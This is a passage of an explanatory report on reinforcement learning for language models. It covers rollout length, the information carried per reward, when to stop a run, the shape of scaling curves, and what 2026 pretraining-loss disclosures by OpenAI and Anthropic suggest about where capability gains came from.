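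There is little public information about the longest rollouts at the leading laboratories. The best-known figure comes from Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In Robert Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview, published in June 2026, Shah says of RL that "for now, we're running it over a week at most". In the 80,000 Hours transcript he is less definite, saying that RL may come to cover "a week or a month at most". He was arguing that RL would probably not teach models to pursue goals over years, and he stressed that he was speaking for himself. His remark suggests that week-long rollouts were conceivable then, but it does not establish that any company was training on them.

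Week-long rollouts would be very hard to combine with thousands of steps. With a maximum lag of eight updates, the developer could update the model only once every 21 hours, so 1,000 steps would take 875 days. Even with twice the permitted lag, they would take 438 days.

Taylor and Taylor propose training a second model, called a value model or critic, to estimate partway through a rollout how well it is likely to end. The system can then update the weights before the final result arrives. This removes much of the wait, but any errors in the estimates carry over into training. Periodic Labs faces a similar delay because it wants to use physical experiments as rewards, and a rollout may finish long before the laboratory has tested its result. Agarwal concludes that such work needs algorithms that can handle very stale rollouts.

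The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses Dwarkesh Patel's question of why AI progress does not seem to have slowed much, when longer tasks ought to slow down training. Part of the explanation may be that early runs were short enough to leave room for longer tasks. R1-Zero needed only eight days, so a developer could make the rollouts several times longer and still finish within a couple of months. A developer can also mix a few long tasks with many short ones and discard the slowest rollouts. Even with these measures, task length would still limit the speed of training if week-long tasks became a large part of it.

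### At most one bit per attempt

A long rollout can end in a very small amount of feedback. If the only reward is pass or fail, and the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time, because the result is then hardest to predict. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is only 0.08. The same holds near the top, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt. With 16 attempts at a task that the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 fail in 85% of groups, and GRPO gets nothing from those.

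In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting each token, which Ord estimates supplies about 3 bits of information for most of the process. In RL, the model might write 10,000 tokens to gain a single bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that it would need about a million tokens per bit.

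If every reward had been pass or fail, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. By comparison, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes, assuming 3 bits per token.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may learn far less in either kind of training. A bit about whether the model completed a useful task may also be far more useful than a bit about the exact wording of an internet comment. Ord guesses that RL can still make a model extremely good at the tasks it trains on, but will improve its other abilities less than pretraining did.

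The main reply is that a skill may need very few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that presents its explanation as speculative, suggests that most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the reward in RL concerns only that task. As evidence, the post cites a simpler method that trains a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts. This gives feedback on every token, so by Ord's count it should be far more efficient than RL, but in practice it works less well.

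In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 additional numbers, which together took up 26 bytes. RL on school-level word problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Ordinary training on example solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached 83%. The RL run used about 90,000 rollouts, so its rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers could hold only 208 bits.

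Some of the gain seems to have come from learning to give answers in the expected form, because elsewhere the paper cites a baseline of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from earlier work. Harder problems also seem to need larger changes to the model. A mathematics version scored 26.7% on AIME with 392 trained numbers and 40% with all its weights trained, though these scores are noisy because AIME is a small test.

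Ord's count is a sound upper limit but a poor guide to how much a model will improve. Even according to the blog post, RL provides few bits of information and could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore train the model further on text that resembles the target tasks to raise its pass rate before RL begins.

They can also try to get more information out of each attempt. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, while *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a written critique of 1,024 tokens could carry up to about 17,600 bits. But most of what a critique carries may be irrelevant, just as most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to a given task.

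A run levels off when the information gained per hour falls, which happens as rollouts grow longer or as the model starts to pass nearly all its tasks. The low information content does not by itself cause this. If every bit took 10,000 times as much compute as in pretraining throughout the run, progress would be slow, but the gains would not fade any faster.

### When to stop

A developer could nearly always improve a model a little more by continuing an RL run. Suppose performance grows log-linearly, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 10 percentage points. With a fixed number of chips, the model would gain about 0.14 points on day 30 and 0.05 points on day 90. It makes sense to stop when another day of improvement is worth less than what the chips could otherwise do that day plus what the developer would lose by releasing the model a day later.

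New tasks can make further training worthwhile. In the run by Chen and colleagues in which the model solved 55% of the problems every time, the average reward stayed flat, and more training on the same problems would have achieved little. Harder tasks would have given the model more to learn. A developer with a steady supply of them may never reach an obvious stopping point. It can also release a checkpoint and continue training from there, much as Cursor extended the training of Composer 1 to make Composer 1.5, so a long RL programme need not delay a release.

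The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to calculate how long a run can usefully last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late allows the developer to buy better chips and use better algorithms. If the computation available per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on the chosen date gets an amount of useful computation proportional to

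L · e^(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. A longer run would lose to one that started later. The answer depends on what improves in the meantime:

| What improves while the developer waits | *g* per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (2022 estimate) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms (2022 estimate) | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets (2022 estimate) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
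| Chips and algorithms (2025 estimate) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The last row comes from a later update by Epoch AI, which assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. The uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also found that training times for the largest language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit around May 2027. That trend covers whole training runs, so it is weak evidence about RL in particular.

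Nine months is a soft limit. By the formula, a 4.3-month run, half the best length, still gets 82% of the useful computation of an 8.6-month run. If a tenfold increase in useful computation adds 10 points, the shorter run loses less than one point. A one-month run gets 28% of the useful computation and loses about 5.5 points. A company with any reason to want its model sooner, such as pressure from competitors, therefore has good grounds to stop well before nine months.

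Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the deadline in their model is artificial, since researchers are often willing to wait for a better result. But they argue that many laboratories start runs at different times, so the one that releases the most heavily trained model in a given quarter will probably have used a run of close to the best length.

A stronger objection, made in the comments on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run*, is that developers save checkpoints regularly and can resume from them with new chips or better algorithms. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run but fixes the training method at the start, and got a limit of 10.2 months. Even that limit may be too strict for RL, because the developer can change the tasks and parts of the algorithm between steps. Replacing the base model is harder.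 When a much better one becomes available, much of the RL may have to start again, and this may be what ends many runs in practice.

Another part of the analysis also applies poorly to RL. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents chips has a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of them. That works when the computation can easily be spread over more chips, but RL steps happen in order, which limits how much extra chips can shorten a run. With day-long rollouts and a maximum lag of eight updates, 1,000 steps take at least 125 days however many chips the developer rents. With week-long rollouts, a run that stopped at Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months would have time for only about 300 steps.

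## How does performance grow with RL compute?

The first premise of the case for scaling RL is that the later steps of a long run still improve the model, and that a developer can forecast by how much. OpenAI's log-linear graph for o1 and the S-shaped curves of Khatri and colleagues are compatible, but they lead to very different forecasts for a run with ten times the compute.

### The ScaleRL experiments

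Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on controlled experiments and named the resulting training recipe ScaleRL. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and more compute meant more passes over the same problems. The researchers held out 1,000 of the problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each of these 16 times and plotted its average pass rate.

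They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The equation applies to one model and one set of tasks. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, about one pass through the problems, because the pass rate climbs quickly at first and only later follows the curve.

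The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and later measurements fell close to the prediction. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing the run to 45,000.

They chose an S-shaped curve because the power law normally used for pretraining gave poor forecasts. A power law fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the asymptote at 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74%. The run actually levelled off near 65%, and the S-shaped curve gave 64.5% from either starting point. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, so a power law finds the right asymptote if it is fitted only to the late part of a run, but by then the developer has already paid for most of the run.

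Predicting the second half of the long run was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. With the values fitted to that run (C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve predicted 98% at 100,000. If the model started from a pass rate of 30%, the second half added about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers allow a margin of 2 points for chance differences between identical runs, so assuming no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been nearly as accurate. Scout had also made about 90% of its gain when the prediction began. These runs are good evidence that the recipe stays stable for more than 7,000 steps and that the plateau is real, but weaker evidence that a developer could forecast the plateau from the steep part of the curve.

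### Why a levelling curve can look like a straight line

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 30% and has an asymptote of 61%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. These numbers are invented except for the asymptote, which matches the standard ScaleRL run.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from quadrupling compute | Gain so far ÷ gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.2% | – | 0.25 |
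| 4,000 | 45.5% | 9.3 points | 1 |
| 16,000 | 54.8% | 9.3 points | 4 |
| 64,000 | 59.2% | 4.4 points | 16 |
| 256,000 | 60.5% | 1.3 points | 64 |

Up to 16,000 GPU-hours, the model makes two equal gains of 9.3 points. The first takes 3,000 GPU-hours and the second takes 12,000, four times as much. A developer who stopped there could reasonably call the growth log-linear, but extending the line would give 64.1% at 64,000 GPU-hours, which is more than this model can ever reach on these tasks with this recipe.

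The last column follows a rule that holds along the whole curve. Rearranging the equation gives

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. With B = 1, quadrupling the compute always quadruples this ratio. Near the asymptote, so little gain remains that even quadrupling the ratio barely changes the pass rate.

The value of B determines how long the growth looks log-linear. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times when B = 1. In the larger mathematics runs by Khatri and colleagues, B was between 1.65 and 2.44, so this took about 6 to 14 times as much compute. For code, B was 1.09 and it took about 56 times as much. A single mathematics run can therefore look log-linear over roughly a tenfold increase in compute. If a company's graph stays straight for much longer than that, either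 its curve is far less steep or something besides compute has changed.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the log-linear law as a simplified version of the S-shaped one, and describes the plateau as out of reach for most runs with limited compute. Both laws accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its data on average, so goodness of fit doesn't settle which is right. In mathematics, both gave highly reliable forecasts for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but the forecasts for coding and planning tasks were more erratic. Forecasting that far ahead is useful for deciding whether to let a run continue, but a company planning a tenfold increase would need forecasts over a much wider range.

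### What raises the asymptote and what only saves compute

A change to the recipe can raise the asymptote or let the model reach it with less compute. Changes that save compute look best in small experiments, while a higher asymptote may show only in a long run.

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a basic recipe similar to GRPO. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer gave the rise from 52% to 61% described earlier. They also changed the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates. DAPO's loss stops reinforcing a token at a set limit, while CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the token's influence but lets the model keep learning from it. CISPO gave a much higher asymptote. The asymptote also rose when they left out groups in which every attempt got the same score, and when they retired problems that the model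 already solved at least 90% of the time.

These asymptotes are rough estimates. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so most of these comparisons stopped at 3,500 to 4,000. Excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours leaves around 15 measurements from which to estimate where the curve will level off.

The researchers then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, hardly any reversal changed the asymptote by more than the 2-point margin, including those of the arithmetic and the loss function. This is probably because several of the fixes address the same instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. More precise arithmetic still helped on the larger Scout model.

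The remaining difference was mostly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stays the same, the model then needs about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain. Avoiding that extra compute is worthwhile, but the benefit is far smaller than the first round of tests suggested.

Larger changes to the set-up did move the asymptote:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Asymptote |
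|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both moved the fitted curve's midpoint to more than four times as much compute. If both runs start at 30%, the curve for longer rollouts stays below the standard one until about 35,000 GPU-hours and finishes 3.5 points higher. A developer who compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would therefore pick the one that does worse in a long run. Scout, the larger model, didn't need more RL compute to pull ahead. It passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the GPU-hours, though it had taken more compute to pretrain.

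With the total batch held constant, it made almost no difference whether the model attempted each problem 8 or 32 times. The researchers also tracked how random the model's choices were, which other work had used to predict performance. In two runs with different batch sizes, this randomness fell at almost the same rate per step, yet the run with larger batches did much better on outside tests.

### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

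Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each set-up three times. Their measure was the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. For a model with N billion parameters trained with compute C, they fitted

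log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here k is the learning efficiency, E sets the height of the line, and K_max is the limit that k approaches as models grow. N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of that limit. For the base models, one fit gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for one with 32 billion and 23% for one with 72 billion. Going from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters therefore raises efficiency only a little.

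By the same formula, halving the error rate of the largest model would take about 430 times as much compute, and halving that of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 2.5 million times as much. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the range of the experiments. Even a power law with no built-in plateau can therefore describe a model that has, for practical purposes, stopped improving.

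A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently the largest model would learn, and a fit to the early part of a run predicted the rest of it. The same formula described Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but with a K_max of only 0.07 to 0.09. A developer can probably reuse the formula for a new family of models but has to measure the constants again.

At low compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one, because each step takes less compute on a smaller model, so the same budget allows more steps. The best number of attempts per problem, or group size, rose with the compute budget, from small groups when compute was scarce to groups of 32 when it was plentiful. This is compatible with the ScaleRL result, because Tan and colleagues let larger groups increase the total number of rollouts, while Khatri and colleagues held that total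 constant.

The runs probably show no plateau because they are short. With a batch size of 512, one pass through 50,000 problems takes only about 100 steps, if the batch size counts problems. The ScaleRL fits leave out this early part of training. The researchers also arranged the problems from easy to hard, so difficulty increased along with compute. An appendix fits the same data with an S-shaped curve that levels off, and this curve predicts the later part of each run well from the first 30%. The experiments therefore support predictable growth early in a run, but they cannot show whether it continues.

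### A long climb with changing tasks and rollout lengths

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives an unusually full account of log-linear growth at a large company. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time. The company started RL from a checkpoint that had never been trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and describes "log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Its largest RL job used 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 generated rollouts.

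There were three such climbs, each producing a specialist model. The first and longest covered mathematics, science and competitive programming, the second covered software engineering and tool use, and the third covered helpfulness and safety. The published graphs show scores on AIME 2025 and difficult programming problems during the first climb, and on repairs to real software during the second.

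The first climb was sometimes interrupted when the numerical mismatch between generation and learning built up until performance collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the weights had already been damaged many steps before the scores fell. Instead, the company took about a million successful rollouts from the run and trained a fresh checkpoint to imitate them, a method it calls self-distillation. RL then continued from this new model, which kept most of the earlier progress.

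Rollouts from a mixture of several late checkpoints worked best. Rollouts from very early in the RL run made the new model worse, and it needed many more steps to recover. Rollouts from only the last checkpoint also gave weaker results once RL resumed, possibly because they were too similar to one another. The company used the same method to move its progress onto newer base models as they became available.

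Microsoft AI also changed GRPO to prevent collapses. DAPO sets a fixed upper limit on how far a token's probability can rise, whereas Microsoft AI uses a controller that adjusts the limit after every step to keep the model's randomness near a target. A second, much looser limit catches extreme changes in probability that the ordinary one lets through. As the company added these and other fixes, it needed fewer restarts.

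Other training conditions also changed as performance rose. The limit on rollout length doubled in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so a late rollout could be 16 times as long as an early one, and the number of steps is a poor measure of compute. The system also chose problems to suit the current model. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the system dropped those with a pass rate below 5% or above 80%. The model then made a full set of 128 attempts at each remaining problem, and the system kept only those with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. As the model improved, the system moved on to harder problems from a collection of more than five million.

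The S-shaped equation applies only while the model and the set of tasks stay the same, so this climb doesn't contradict it. In the ScaleRL experiments, longer rollouts and a larger model each raised the asymptote. A developer who makes such a change when progress slows starts a new curve with a higher asymptote, and a series of these curves can look like one long straight line. This probably happened here, though confirming it would take a second climb with the base model, problems and length limit held constant. The same may be true of the step from o1 to o3, since OpenAI could have changed the tasks or the starting model as well as using ten times the compute.

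On this reading, log-linear growth continues for long only if the developer supplements compute with a steady supply of harder problems, room for longer reasoning and, occasionally, a better base model. Growth then depends on whether people keep finding such improvements, which is much harder to forecast than the curve of a single run.

Microsoft AI merged the three specialists by training one model to imitate their rollouts. Reasoning and competitive programming made up 56% of the examples and 89% of the tokens. A short final round of RL improved safety and style. The company had to keep some science and coding problems in this round because performance on complex reasoning otherwise declined slowly. The finished model scored 97% on AIME 2025, so further training could raise that score by at most three points.

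### Two games and an unbounded score

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a measure that, unlike a pass rate, has no maximum in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. At Google DeepMind, they trained small networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They did not study language models, but training these networks took so few resources that they could test forecasts over a much wider range of compute.

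One study compared agents using Elo, the rating system from chess. Two trained agents play the same set of game levels separately, and the higher score wins each level. The results of all such pairings give each agent a rating. In runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute of another would therefore beat it on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax.

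The mean game score was much harder to predict. In Starpilot it followed a log-linear law over the fitted range but departed from it at higher compute, and in Craftax it did not follow one even within that range. A game's designers choose the size of its rewards, so an agent can improve steadily while its score jumps or stays flat. Elo avoids this by counting only which agent did better. A difference in Elo is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning, so if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the win rate against a fixed opponent follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off.

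With ten times the compute used in the fits, the Elo forecasts were off by about 40 to 45 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. With a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high, meaning the predicted agent would beat the real one on 61% of levels. That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but the last tenfold increase in compute helped less than forecast. For networks of the size the law recommended, it added 210 points in Starpilot instead of 241, and only 123 in Craftax instead of 224. Growth may have started to slow, or the recommended size may have been wrong for the largest runs, where Zheng and colleagues tested no other sizes.

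The best network size generally increased with compute, but in Craftax the trend briefly reversed. A larger network did better at 10¹⁴ operations, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the game's structure caused this. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy. Later they learned to enter a dungeon, which gives more reward, and largely stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

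Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no scaling law for every RL environment, because performance growth depends on how the rewards interact with what the agent has already learned. RL on language models combines rewards for many different skills, so one skill could displace another in the same way, and an average over tasks might hide this. The game experiments show only that such displacement can happen, and small networks learning from scratch may be more prone to it than a language model that already has most of the skills it needs.

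Elo also has a drawback for a company deciding what to buy, because it ranks agents against one another without measuring how well any of them performs the task. One agent could score 200 points higher than another even if both fail at most of what a customer wants.

### From mathematics problems to agents

The ScaleRL curves show the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this because researchers measure pretraining loss in a similar way. Scores on AIME 2024 rose along with the held-out pass rate, but with small batches, scores on outside mathematics tests stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate continued to rise. Tan and colleagues found that gains on the training problems carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to code or science.

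The open experiments are also small by industry standards. The longest ScaleRL run used about a seventieth of the GPU-hours that Reflection AI reported for Beam, on a model with only 8 billion parameters. The formula also held for Scout and for a run that mixed mathematics with code, where each subject followed its own smooth curve. A frontier run might follow the same formula with different constants, or it might fail in ways that do not appear at this scale. A similar problem arose in the study with GSPO, a loss function that sometimes made training diverge. The researchers could recover by restarting from a checkpoint with the 8-billion-parameter model, but with Scout the problem kept coming back.

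There is stronger evidence that RL improves agents than that the size of the improvement can be predicted. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system for training agents that use tools, and reports steady improvement in all three additional domains it tested. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the pass rate rose from 40% to about 90%. Rising curves like this show that RL works for these agents, but they aren't enough to estimate where the gains will end.

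*Qwen-CUA* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, and reports that performance grew with model size, the number of tasks and the infrastructure for running them. After each run, the developers looked for tasks and subjects where the model was still weak, and changed both the worked examples and the RL tasks before the next run. The resulting graph therefore combines the effects of compute and better-chosen training material. Holding the tasks constant would give a cleaner measurement but probably a worse agent, so companies have little reason to run that experiment at full scale.

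## How much of recent progress came from reinforcement learning?

Company graphs such as Microsoft AI's reflect too many changes at once to show how much RL added to a finished model. Two disclosures in late 2026 make it possible to roughly separate gains made in pretraining from those made afterward. On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic published those of its Claude models. The loss describes the base model and, as Kaplan stresses, does not depend on the RL that follows. If two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

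### What the companies measured

Both companies disclosed log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token of a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

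GPT-4o's loss is 0.904, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 40% (e^(−0.904) ≈ 0.40), as a geometric mean. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%. OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase and Anthropic used different text, so the losses can't be used to rank one company's models against the other's.

Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss either, according to OpenAI's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in capability because of RL, longer reasoning, or both.

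The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score, accounting for how hard each benchmark is. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version, which covers both companies' models.

### Equal loss, different capability

A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values from Anthropic's charts. 凤凰网 reports the same index scores for the four OpenAI models.

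| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, gained 10.5 points over those eight months with no visible change in loss. Epoch AI has estimated that the best score on the public index rises by 16.6 points a year, or about 11 points in eight months, a rate Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Anthropic's improvements after pretraining were thus enough on their own to keep these models improving at roughly the pace of the frontier.

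OpenAI's models gained even more. The index rose 22 points in the about eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which also supports Kourabi and Patel's belief that OpenAI built both on the same base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

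GPT-4.5 helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI improved it mainly through pretraining and did not train it to reason at length. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the better base model helped, but 12 points lower than o3, which had a worse base model. Kaplan uses GPT-4.5 and o3 to argue against limits on AI development that rely on loss alone, because such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

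The benefit also seems to shrink quickly in the OpenAI scores. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, while going from o1 to o3, which used about ten times as much training compute, added 6.5. If another tenfold increase also added 6.5 points, it would equal less than five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Even that estimate assumes that compute alone produced the gain from o1 to o3.

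These comparisons are strong evidence that something after pretraining made the models much better, but weaker evidence that RL was the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering, and 7.6 of the 10.5 points came with that release. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration, which would normally let them reason for longer, and tested OpenAI's in the public configuration. Part of the gain therefore came from using more compute per answer.

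Base models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Two models can predict code equally well even though one has learned much more mathematics. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that a developer can make the loss look worse, without weakening the final model after RL, by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to do this deliberately when they trained the models in the table, but ordinary differences in method could have a similar effect.

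### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

In an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Over nine months, that is a drop of almost 0.12 instead of less than 0.02. The fit excludes an unreleased model from November 2026, which had a still lower loss of 0.732.

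Anthropic's loss fell too, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat.

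Base models have improved so much that it would be wrong to credit the gains of 2026 to RL alone. Pachocki goes further and thinks that later methods mostly harness what pretraining produces. His post links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. But the models at 0.76 had also been through a great deal of RL, and o1 and o3 acquired new abilities while the loss stayed the same. Matching abilities to loss values therefore cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL.

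Kaplan agrees that the loss is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll reports that he objects that large-scale RL brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, so the loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less about the history than about what to measure. Either could accept Raschka's account, in which pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Both executives were also arguing about policy, since Pachocki had proposed using the loss to set common limits on AI development. Each supported his argument with figures that his own company chose to release.

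### Is the faster fall real?

METR's factor of seven comes from about a dozen models, only a few of them released after the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The test text is code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, which could lower the loss on code without making the models better at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that OpenAI itself describes the held-out dataset as small. He also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, which changes the loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, it could distort comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it would not explain a break in 2026.

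Ivanov tested the worry about code on models with downloadable weights. He measured their loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all published after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and which kind he used made little difference to his results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule out a problem specific to OpenAI's codebase. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models in the same family might predict it unusually well.

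The fall could also be real without marking a lasting change of pace. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company applied two years of accumulated research to a new base model around March 2026 and had plenty of compute to follow up quickly with larger runs. The longer record fits this explanation. The loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022, when it was about 0.99, to Astra in November 2026, which is much slower than the recent rate and much faster than the earlier one. The next few base models should help test this explanation, because a company that is only catching up will run out of postponed improvements.

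Capability did not speed up along with pretraining, which makes it harder to credit pretraining for recent progress. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index has a break in early 2026 that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss that was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to Astra would have added about 50 points from pretraining alone, but the score rose by only 27.4 in total.

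Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in December 2026. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Models can write as much as they need on both indices. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, the index could rise steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports. The hypothesis fits the models with equal loss well, but nobody has yet published a direct measurement of how efficiently each model uses its tokens.

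### An estimate from open models

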